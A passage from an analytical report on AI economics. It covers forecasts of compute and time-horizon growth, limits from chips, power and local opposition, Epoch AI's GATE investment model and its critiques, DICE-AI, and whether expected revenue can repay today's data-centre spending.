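2. Algorithms follow the Jones law, with experiment compute as the only research input. In steady growth, efficiency therefore grows at the rate of experiment compute multiplied by the return to research.
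3. Training and experiment compute grow at the same rate.

Together these give:

g_Y = e × (1 + r) × g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of research and training compute, r is the return to research, and e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Both the time horizon and compute grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means e stayed constant. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

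Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and cite a return of 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, these figures imply that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which is close to the trend they started from. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

The researchers tested whether e is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share algorithms. A single value of e explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within each family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But they don't consider the test decisive. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

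The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections as reported in September 2025, in which compute follows its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. With this slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute slows. If larger training runs also bring diminishing gains, as the levelling-off suggests, the delay to a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

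The dates already look too late. In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A working month is about 167 hours, so even at the old doubling time of seven months, time horizons would reach one month by about 2028.

More recent estimates of the time horizon's doubling time are nearer four months, or eightfold growth a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so under their model, research compute would also have to grow about eightfold a year. Anthropic may have come close, since its spending on training, research and internal use rose nearly fivefold in a year and each dollar bought more compute. But OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled in 2025, so progress may depend less strictly on compute than the model assumes.

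The most questionable assumption is that research needs only compute. This rules out acceleration from AI researchers working on a fixed number of chips, so the forecast applies only if that acceleration doesn't happen. Leaving out human researchers matters less. When Whitfill and colleagues include them, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They seem to have given labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute, but swapping the weights changes the 45% figure by only a few percentage points.

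### Chips, electricity and local consent

Supply problems could slow compute growth well before spending reaches a tenth of world output. Anthropic is already short of compute. Laboratories compete for the output of a few suppliers. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast memory those chips need.

Higher prices can increase chip supply fairly quickly if factories can switch suitable production lines from other products. After that, the industry needs new factories, and the estimates Davidson found for building one range from two to five years. Extra spending takes even longer to produce better chip designs. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings in compute per dollar. But if annual spending has long grown by 5%, cumulative spending equals about 20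 years of spending at the current level. Even if annual spending suddenly started growing by 17% a year, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10% annual growth.

Electricity supply may be harder to expand than chip production. Gui and Dai cite International Energy Agency (IEA) figures showing that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA projects that their consumption will more than double by 2030.

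The IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with current growth in AI compute. Suppose AI used a tenth of data centres' electricity in 2024, AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and chips do 40% more calculation per unit of electricity each year. AI alone would then use about 7,000 TWh in 2030, roughly a quarter of all the electricity the world used in 2024. The starting share and the efficiency gain are illustrative, but if the starting share were half as large, AI would reach that level less than a year later. Either electricity supply has to grow much faster than the IEA expects, or compute growth has to slow.

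Utilities can get some extra power from existing plants. Gui and Dai cite cases in which utilities ran coal and gas plants harder, postponed closures and reopened plants that had shut. New gas plants built for data centres take longer, and even a finished plant or data centre may have to queue for a grid connection. Developers usually can't pay to skip the queue, because the grid operator first has to check whether the lines can carry the load and may need to build new ones. Generating power on site avoids some of the wait.

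Local opposition is a newer problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a June 2026 report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of the year after local resistance. Cancellations over the past three years came to $85 billion, only about 12% of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026 alone, so opposition has not yet stopped the expansion. It would matter more if it spread to the few places that already have spare power.

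| Limit | What higher prices can do soon | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Move production from other goods, often within a year | Build factories, in two to five years |
| Electricity | Run old plants harder or reopen them, within months or a few years | Build plants, over several years |
| Grid connections | Pay for generators on site | Build lines and substations, over several years |
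| Local opposition | Compensate residents or move the project | Win wider public support, with no clear timetable |
| World output | Nothing | Grow the economy |

If investment can relieve a shortage of chips or power in three years, the shortage changes what a planner should buy as well as delaying the spending. A planner who expects such a shortage should buy fewer chips at inflated prices now and spend more on chip factories and power plants.

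### How missing limits bias the models

None of these models includes every limit, and the omissions don't all push in the same direction.

| Model | Limits it includes | What it leaves out | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Pace of chip production, maximum share of world output | Rising chip prices, delays in training and deploying AI | Compute looks too cheap and AI's effects arrive too early |
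| Cunningham and colleagues, with the economic loop | Total output | Changes in the share spent on compute, construction delays | Growth is too slow while the share rises, and too fast when supply is tight |
| Gui and Dai | Cost of energy | Chip supply and construction time | Developers can expand too easily |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's planned budget | AI researchers who can make up for scarce compute | Progress is too slow if they can |

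Davidson tried to use his own judgement to correct for some of his omissions. His simulations gave a 10% chance that AI would take more than 12.5 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. According to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, his own estimate gave a 10% chance of more than 20 years, partly to allow for the missing delays. His median stayed at about three years.

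Adding a missing limit to a model doesn't always lower its forecast of growth. A speaker on Epoch After Hours, Epoch AI's podcast, points out that the neglected bottleneck may have been holding back the past growth that modellers use to calibrate their equations. For example, if a shortage of power has kept laboratories from running their best experiments, past data will make research look less productive than it is. Progress would speed up more than the model predicts once new power plants open.

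## How the GATE model arrives at 25 trillion dollars of investment

Epoch AI's GATE includes several of these limits, among them a steep cost for expanding the chip supply quickly. Its planner still puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, roughly 24% of world output. The model has three modules. One turns spending into effective compute, one turns effective compute into automated tasks, and one divides the economy's output between consumption and investment.

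### From dollars to effective compute

The planner can buy chips, pay for research that makes new chips better, or pay for research that makes algorithms more efficient. *GATE* describes both kinds of research with a version of the Jones law. For software it is:

g_S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025, g_S is its growth rate, and I is annual spending on software research. GATE's φ equals one minus the φ in the usual form of the law, so a positive value here means progress gets harder.

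By default, φ is 0.32 and λ is 0.14. (One table in the paper lists λ as 0.0625, but the paper's value of θ is consistent only with 0.14.) Epoch AI started from the Stockfish study's λ of 0.4 and lowered it because doubling a research budget doesn't double the labour it buys. As a result, ten times the budget makes algorithms improve only 38% faster.

The model also caps the efficiency of algorithms at 10,000 times its 2025 level, and efficiency grows more slowly as the remaining distance to that cap, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks. After a hundredfold improvement, a fixed budget would raise efficiency by about 8% a year, compared with 70% at the start.

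Chips add to effective compute directly, but they become very expensive when the planner hurries. Let x be the new chips as a fraction of the existing stock, and V the value of that stock at normal prices. With the default settings, installing the new chips within a year costs:

V × [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] / 8

| Chips added in one year, as a share of the stock | Cost as a multiple of the normal price |
|---|---|
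| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years, which Epoch AI based on a survey of 635 chip-factory projects. The fourth power is a judgement by Epoch AI, which uses a square for ordinary capital and assumed that the specialised supply chain for AI chips is much harder to expand. In the model, 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

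Because of these costs, the $25 trillion mostly measures how much the planner will pay to add chips quickly. The published defaults set the compute available for running AI at 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would cost only $10 billion at normal prices. If all the money were spent on chips, the formula implies that the model's starting budget of $200 billion would add about 1.3 times the existing stock in the first year, and that $25 trillion would add about 5.4 times. The planner therefore pays 125 times as much for roughly four times as many chips.

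### From effective compute to automated tasks

The second module assigns a share of all tasks to each level of training compute. AI can already do 10% of tasks at the start. That share stays flat until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises steadily with every tenfold increase, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 FLOP. Between those two points the share of tasks, f, is:

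f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because a model can do more if it runs for longer. This adjustment is equivalent to at most a 316-fold larger training run. Each tenfold increase in C adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks that can be automated. The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training has to grow about 230-fold before automation begins to spread.

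According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model treats all training as one continuous run, to which the planner adds compute every year. This simplification matters little while compute grows exponentially, because the newest compute makes up most of the total.

The numbers in the formula have much weaker support than its precision suggests. The requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP comes from Bio Anchors, which compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI based the point where automation starts to spread on studies of which tasks AI might be able to do within about a decade. It set the starting share at 10% partly to make the model match the small share of world output spent on computing.

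Once AI can do a task, the planner can run "digital workers" on it. Their number is the inference compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. That requirement rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. With 2025 algorithms, one H100 chip could therefore replace 30 million people on the easiest task, but replacing one person on the hardest would take 33 chips.

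### What the planner maximises

The third module combines labour and ordinary capital into output:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, such as buildings and machines. A is a constant, so AI can't speed up growth by helping other sciences. T is total labour, human and digital, added up over all tasks:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

T_i is the labour on task i. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Its default of −0.65, which is unrelated to the 0.65 in the output equation, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. Epoch AI chose this default to be roughly midway between the values of ρ implied by published elasticities of 0.45 and 0.87.

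The planner then maximises the welfare of a typical household over time:

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β is a discount rate of 5% a year and n is population growth of 0.25%. The parameter η (eta), set at 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At that value, when consumption doubles, another dollar adds 37% as much welfare as before.

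To find the best plan, a computer starts with a guess about how to divide each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and how to split compute between training and inference. It then repeatedly adjusts the plan in whichever direction raises welfare. The search covers 160 years in one-year steps, but users see only the first 80.

### The results

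The 24% share is close to the world's current savings rate, about 27% of output according to the paper. The planner moves resources out of conventional capital and into chip factories and data centres years before AI produces much. Investment in compute alone may exceed 10% of world output, around fifty times its level in early 2025, according to *GATE*'s launch announcement, which gave a slightly lower total of 20%.

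World economic growth then rises quickly, reaching 23% in 2027 in the default run. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho of Epoch AI call this prediction extremely unlikely to come true. Growth passes 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do about 50–70% of them. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that the acceleration came so early.

A simplified calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose there are plenty of digital workers for every task AI can do, displaced people move to the remaining tasks, and capital stays fixed. If the automated share of tasks rises from 30% to 38% in one year, T grows by 36% and output by 22%. Under the formula in the second module, that eight-point rise requires effective training compute to grow only 3.4-fold. Physical training compute alone has been growing four- to fivefold a year.

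Past the threshold, then, ordinary progress in AI can produce very fast growth. This is because the model assumes that each tenfold increase in compute lets AI do the same additional share of all tasks, and that firms use AI on a task as soon as it is capable and affordable. If the same increase in compute automated two percentage points of tasks instead of eight, output in the example would grow by about 5%.

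### What arriving one year sooner is worth

Potlogea and Ho attribute the size of the investment to the potential value of automating labor. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do all their work could capture much of that. A planner who expects such a large return will invest a great deal to get it earlier.

Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year forever, and extra spending today makes it arrive after nine years instead of ten. The world gains one extra year of benefits, in year ten. At a discount rate of 5%, that year is worth 50/1.05¹⁰, or about $31 trillion today. At 10%, it is worth about $19 trillion.

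Both figures assume that automation will certainly work and that the spending will certainly speed it up. Any doubt reduces them in proportion.

| Chance that the spending brings full automation a year forward | Value today at 5% | Value today at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $31 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 50% | $15 trillion | $9.6 trillion |
| 10% | $3.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 1% | $0.3 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

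With a 10% chance of success, spending $25 trillion to bring automation forward by one year would be a terrible investment, but it could make sense if it brought automation forward by many years. In GATE, adjustment costs largely determine how much time a given amount of spending saves.

The 10% discount rate isn't especially pessimistic. GATE's planner discounts the future by 5% a year and also gives less weight to extra consumption when people are richer. If consumption grows by 3% a year, together these reduce the $31 trillion to about $20 trillion. If consumption grows by 20% a year, they reduce it to about $2 trillion, or to $13–14 trillion if the prize grows along with the economy.

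AI could also earn more than it adds to world output. If AI takes over $50 trillion of existing work and the people who did it have nothing else to do, AI's owners are richer but the world produces no more than before. A planner counts only the additional output. Under GATE's output equation, adding $50 trillion to a $110 trillion economy with capital fixed would require AI to increase the total supply of labour by 78%. That increase is modest by the model's standards, but automating existing work would not produce it on its own.

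### Research spillovers, investor doubt and workers who can't switch

Epoch AI added three optional settings to make the results less extreme.

The first allows for spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. The planner underestimates how well research works, makes a plan for the whole simulation on that basis, and never corrects the mistake. When Potlogea and Ho had the planner treat each dollar of research as if it were ten cents, initial investment hardly changed.

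The small effect of this setting doesn't show that private companies would want to invest nearly as much as the planner. With λ at 0.14, cutting the effective research budget to a tenth lowers its perceived contribution to progress by only 28%. (The paper's formula for the return on an extra research dollar leaves out a division by ten in this case. Taken literally, the formula would make research look more attractive.) The setting also doesn't change the return on chips, but in reality a company that buys chips has to share their benefits with customers, and competition may force it to pass most of those benefits on.

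Investor uncertainty has a larger effect. In this version, the planner doesn't know whether AI will ever be able to do every task. Potlogea and Ho set equal chances that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. The planner learns which is true only when training runs become large enough to pass the 30% mark. With spillovers and uncertainty together, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion.

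Investment falls by little more than a third, although the chance of full automation has halved. This is probably partly because even the disappointing outcome is valuable in this model, where automating 30% of tasks already brings very rapid growth. The planner is also certain how much compute each step takes. Every path it considers follows the same line relating compute to the share of tasks automated, until one path levels off, whereas real investors don't know where the line starts or how steep it is. An investor who thought automation might stall at 12% of tasks, or need a thousand times more compute, would have much stronger reasons to wait.

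The third setting stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. If AI labour is unlimited on half of all tasks, this restriction means total labour T rises 2.9-fold instead of 5.8-fold. With all three settings switched on, GATE still predicts 12% growth once AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. It also predicts growth above 30% around full automation.

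### Objections to the model

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. For the whole economy to average that rate, every industry would have to grow that fast, including hand mining and cleaning.

Their main technical objection is that GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so it treats trimming a hedge and driving a bus as being as interchangeable as washing hair and cutting it. They also point out that automating a task may save no labour. For example, software now writes their podcast's transcripts, but without it they would probably have no transcripts.

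Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, calls the model an impressive achievement and recommends it for a journal. But he doubts that ρ would stay constant while AI takes over the economy. AI that does routine work makes experienced professionals more valuable, but a later version might supervise or replace them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changes over time or differs between industries.

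Changing ρ within a plausible range alters the numbers but doesn't remove the acceleration. If ρ is −2, which means much tighter bottlenecks, growth in the example where automation rises from 30% to 38% is 13% instead of 22%. This fits Epoch AI's finding that stronger bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration. The function linking compute to automated tasks matters more, and Benzell and Fradkin too criticise its shape as having no particular justification.

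GATE also leaves out robots and the time firms need to adopt new technology. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge both omissions, but argue that each added bottleneck makes it harder to tell whether a result comes from the model or from the modeller's choices. That is a reasonable concern about optional additions, but physical work needs machines regardless of what the modeller chooses. Adoption delays also reduce the value of investing early. If firms took five years to put fully capable AI to work, the $31 trillion in the illustration would fall to $24 trillion, and the $19 trillion to $12 trillion.

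Market power is harder to assess. Golub notes that the planner's choices would match the market's if markets were complete and research had no spillovers. Real AI companies might hold back output to keep prices high, in which case the planner's path is too fast, but they might also overinvest for a while because each hopes to become the monopolist. The model has no prices, wages or interest rates, so nobody can compare its predictions with what financial markets expect.

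Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticises the model as too conservative in a review for Epoch AI. He considers its assumptions "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". This largely matches the equations, in which a larger training run adds nothing once the share of automated tasks reaches 100%, although an AI system better than any scientist could do work that no number of human-level ones could. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own expectations.

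Greenblatt also doubts that GATE properly represents AI speeding up AI research. Research progress in the model depends on spending, and smarter AI researchers have no separate effect. Potlogea and Ho accept that the software-only acceleration people usually describe can't happen in GATE. Algorithms could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%.

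Potlogea and Ho cite these criticisms from both directions as one reason to take the model seriously. But the omissions may affect different results, so they don't necessarily cancel out. If AI could improve rapidly through software alone, growth might come sooner than GATE predicts, but the planner might also need far fewer chips, making the hardware spending in GATE's results too high.

The gap between the model and real investors remains unexplained. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear future regulation or special taxes on AI profits, may not know what automating physical work will cost, or may find it hard to believe in a future so unlike the past. They also accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong. They conclude that GATE should move people at least somewhat towards thinking that the world invests too little in AI, subject to the harms AI may cause.

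GATE's $25 trillion result is a much weaker claim than a recommendation to invest that amount. Epoch AI says that the model's output isn't Epoch's own forecast, that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers, and that the search for the best plan sometimes goes wrong. It advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result still appears.

### A smaller optimum in a climate model

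A planner with more modest expectations of AI invests much less. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the world economy and the climate. The resulting model, DICE-AI, also solves for the investment that maximises welfare, but it subtracts the damage caused by AI's emissions.

They consider two possible futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology, and output per person grows by around 2.1% a year. In the other, AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

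| AI's effect on the economy | Best AI investment in 2100 with weak climate policy | With warming held below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Like earlier information technology | 3.3% of output | 3.7% of output |
| Like the Industrial Revolution | 5.1% of output | 12.7% of output |

The optimum for 2050 in the more modest future is about 2% under weak climate policy. The highest figure in the table is about half of what GATE's planner spends in its first year, and it is for a year 75 years later.

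In DICE-AI, stricter climate policy encourages the AI industry despite its heavy energy use, because warming damages the economy in which AI would earn its return. Under weak policy, climate costs cancel out about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest future and a quarter in the transformative one. An optimal carbon tax reduces those losses to about 4% and 1%.

The gap between GATE and DICE-AI comes largely from their different assumptions about AI. Ye and colleagues took their growth rates from the existing literature and have no threshold beyond which AI can do all work, so their planner has no enormous gain to bring forward. Their figures therefore don't refute GATE's, but they do show that even an AI-driven industrial revolution, at the pace of the first one, would not by itself justify spending a quarter of world output.

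### When AI might cause a catastrophe

Warming in DICE-AI makes people poorer, but some researchers worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. GATE's planner can't account for this risk because its welfare depends only on consumption. Golub's review raises the issue. Spillovers are a reason to expect too little research, but AI companies also don't bear all the harm they risk causing, so slowing down might make society better off.

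Charles Jones has written two papers on this problem. *The AI Dilemma* weighs growth against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* examines the cost of prevention. The trade-off in the first paper depends on how much people value becoming richer compared with staying alive, and GATE's welfare function can illustrate this trade-off.

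Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. The six is an assumption, but people do pay far more to avoid a risk of death than the consumption they would lose. If AI multiplies consumption by m, the gain per year, measured in years of today's consumption, is:

G = (1 − m^(1−η)) / (η − 1)

A planner choosing between AI and no AI at all would accept a one-off risk of extinction of up to G/(6 + G).

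| η | Highest acceptable risk if people become 10 times as rich | If they become 1,000 times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (where G is the logarithm of m) | 28% | 54% |
| 1.45, GATE's default | 19% | 26% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

When η is above 1, extra money can add only a limited amount of welfare. At an η of 2, making everyone a thousand times as rich instead of ten times as rich hardly changes how large a risk of extinction is worth taking. The enormous growth in GATE is therefore a much weaker reason to risk extinction than to invest.

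These percentages are high because the calculation compares having the technology with never having it. A planner deciding how fast to build faces a different choice, since building more slowly only delays the benefits. Building a year sooner adds one year of gains, while extinction destroys every later year too. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra risk the planner should accept to gain one year is only 5% of the figure in the table. With GATE's η and a tenfold rise in consumption, that is about one percentage point. If another year of safety work would lower the risk of extinction by more than that, the planner should wait.

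If AI also saved lives, the planner would accept more risk, because people whom better medicine could have saved would die during a delay. A planner who cared more about future generations would use a lower discount rate and accept less risk.

The planner could also spend money on reducing the risk of extinction. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. Counting only the benefit to Americans, a $100 billion safety programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much such a programme would lower the risk, and GATE has no category of spending for it.

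## Whether expected revenue can pay for today's AI spending

GATE's planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the leading builders of American data centres, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, spent just over $400 billion on capital investment that year. That is about a sixtieth of the planner's figure. The two totals don't cover quite the same things, since GATE includes the whole world and spending on research, while the five firms also buy warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI. But no plausible correction would close the gap. Even the $800 billion or more that the firms may spend in 2026 is only about a thirtieth of the planner's 2025 figure.

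In the planner's problem, AI investment only has to be worthwhile for the world as a whole, while the firms' shareholders and lenders have to get their money back from customers. Lenders matter more in 2026 because the five firms' capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. The firms are covering the difference with leases, joint ventures and private credit.

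### What AI companies earn

In October 2026, Anthropic released its prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives the figures for all of 2025.

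| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion | 159% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that involved no spending. The charge arose because some investors hold notes that they can exchange for shares, and those notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose.

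OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* quotes a more cautious estimate of around $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Cloud companies also earn revenue from AI, but adding all of it would count some dollars twice, because some of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay them for compute.

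Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much on its product in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). But Anthropic has to book compute years before it knows how much customers will use. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely can't cancel. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion over the coming decade.

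If Anthropic spent that $807 billion evenly over ten years and compute stayed at 55% of revenue, its revenue would have to average about $147 billion a year. That is a little over three times its second-quarter rate, which seems achievable for a company that has just grown 14-fold. Investors are counting on much more. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify a $965 billion valuation, and by late October some investors were valuing it at about $1.5 trillion.

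### Break-even for one data centre

A data centre breaks even when its revenue covers its running costs, its purchase price and the return investors require. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt (MW) campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Goldman Sachs's assumptions for a newer Nvidia chip give a similar total of about $8 billion.

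The annual payment that repays an investment I over n years, with a return of r, is:

I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

With a required return of 10%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the computing equipment lasts five years, repaying $5.6 billion takes $1.48 billion a year.
2. Buildings and power lines last longer. Over 20 years, repaying $2.6 billion takes $0.31 billion a year.
3. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $0.12 billion a year. Suppose that staff, repairs and insurance bring the running costs to $0.3 billion.
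4. The owner therefore has to collect about $2.1 billion a year in rent.
5. The tenant, an AI developer, also has to pay its researchers and sales staff. If rent takes 55% of its revenue, as compute did at Anthropic, customers have to pay the developer $3.8 billion a year.

So each dollar invested has to bring in about 46 cents a year from final customers. The 20-year life and the running costs are illustrative, but they affect this figure much less than how long the chips last. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University notes that the big cloud companies assume five to six years and questions whether that is realistic. A chip that still works after five years can earn little if newer chips do the same calculations for far less money.

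### What the American buildout requires

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, has revised his estimate of national spending on data centres twice. His March 2026 draft gave $8.2 trillion for 200 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres. The September version gave $10.3 trillion for 2025–2032, including early spending on projects that will open after 2032. The October version allows for cancelled and downsized projects and gives nearly $9 trillion, with 188 GW in operation by 2032, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026).

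That is about 3.2% of American GDP each year. Railways, the next most expensive buildout in his comparison, took 2.2% in the late nineteenth century. The Indian Express reports that the American AI sector would need annual revenue of about $3.55 trillion by 2032 to earn a 10% return.

The campus example gives nearly the same answer. A capacity of 188 GW equals 940 such campuses, and at $3.8 billion a year each, they need about $3.6 trillion a year from customers. The close match is partly luck because the inputs are illustrative, but the example can show how much the required revenue depends on how long the chips last.

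| Life of the chips | Rent per campus each year | Customer revenue for 188 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.9 billion | $4.9 trillion |
| 4 years | $2.4 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| 5 years | $2.1 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.9 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| 8 years | $1.7 billion | $2.8 trillion |

The required return has a smaller effect. If chips last five years, accepting a 5% return instead of 10% lowers the revenue needed from $3.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion. Most of that revenue goes toward replacing equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete.

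Revenue of about $100 billion today would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach $3.55 trillion in 2032. AI companies have recently grown much faster than that, but from a tiny base. At 60% a year, revenue would be only $1.7 trillion in 2032 and would reach the target about a year and a half late. By then, the chips bought in 2027 would have reached the end of their five-year life.

The target is about a tenth of average American GDP over the period, and consumer subscriptions can't cover it. PIMCO, an investment firm, calculates that 4.9 billion people paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year, a third of what Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate requires. The rest would have to come mainly from businesses, for work that they now pay people to do or that nobody does yet. A Bain & Company study cited by The Indian Express similarly found that productivity gains in existing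 markets won't justify the current spending, so AI companies will need new markets, perhaps in robotics or new materials.

Firms haven't yet spent most of the $9 trillion, and they can cut later projects if revenue disappoints, which would also lower the revenue they need. An investor in 2026 is therefore betting on the projects now under way and has an option on the rest. Long commitments like Anthropic's make that option less valuable.

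Morgan Stanley is more optimistic. It divides the growth in the five big firms' after-tax operating profit by the capital they added, and finds a return of nearly 40% in early 2026. Business Today's *AI spending is surging, but when does it create value?* reports that the bank expects this return to fall to about 23% in 2027, still far above the firms' 8% cost of capital. But the ratio includes all profit growth, even growth that advertising or online shopping would have brought without the new investment. Some of the profit also comes from renting compute to AI developers that pay with investors' money, so the firms could be earning excellent returns while the developers and their backers lose money.

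### What share of AI's gains investors must capture

Customers won't keep paying more for AI than it is worth to them, so the required revenue can be compared with forecasts of AI's economic value. Kshirsagar uses the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030, the same ones Korinek and colleagues modelled. In these scenarios, AI adds $540 billion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion a year to American GDP, in 2025 dollars.

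For costs, he starts from a Goldman Sachs estimate that American data centre investment will reach $581 billion in 2026, and assumes it grows by 16% a year after that. About two-thirds of this investment pays for computing equipment, which comes to $2.88 trillion between 2025 and 2030. Spread over a six-year life, the equipment costs $480 billion a year.

That figure excludes investors' returns, buildings and running costs. With a 10% return and the other assumptions from the campus example, the annual cost in 2030 rises to about $985 billion. If developers spend 55% of their revenue on compute, customers have to pay about $1.8 trillion.

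| Scenario for 2030 | AI's addition to GDP | Share needed to repay the equipment only | Share needed for all data centre costs and a 10% return | Share needed if developers' other costs are included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $540 billion | 89% | 182% | 332% |
| Substantial | $2.8 trillion | 17% | 35% | 64% |
| Extreme | $10.9 trillion | 4% | 9% | 16% |

The spending can't pay for itself in the modest scenario. In the substantial one, where AI can perform half of all knowledge work, AI companies and their suppliers would have to collect almost two-thirds of the gains as revenue. That would be a large share in a competitive market, because rivals undercut one another and, as Kshirsagar points out, businesses may switch to small, efficient models that run on their own machines. Only in the extreme scenario could customers keep most of the benefit while investors earned their 10%.

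The comparison is too harsh for two reasons. It counts only American gains, but people around the world pay for AI that runs in American data centres. If a third of revenue came from abroad, the 64% in the substantial scenario would fall to about 43%. It also counts equipment bought in 2030 against that year alone, though much of it will serve demand in the early 2030s.

Kshirsagar warns that AI companies could also capture some of the roughly $16 trillion a year that American employers spend on labour. But total labour income rises in all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 56% because capital income grows much faster. Kshirsagar doubts that AI companies can capture a large share of wages while AI only helps with separate tasks, since the employer, the worker and the customer usually split the savings.

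### Why private and social returns differ

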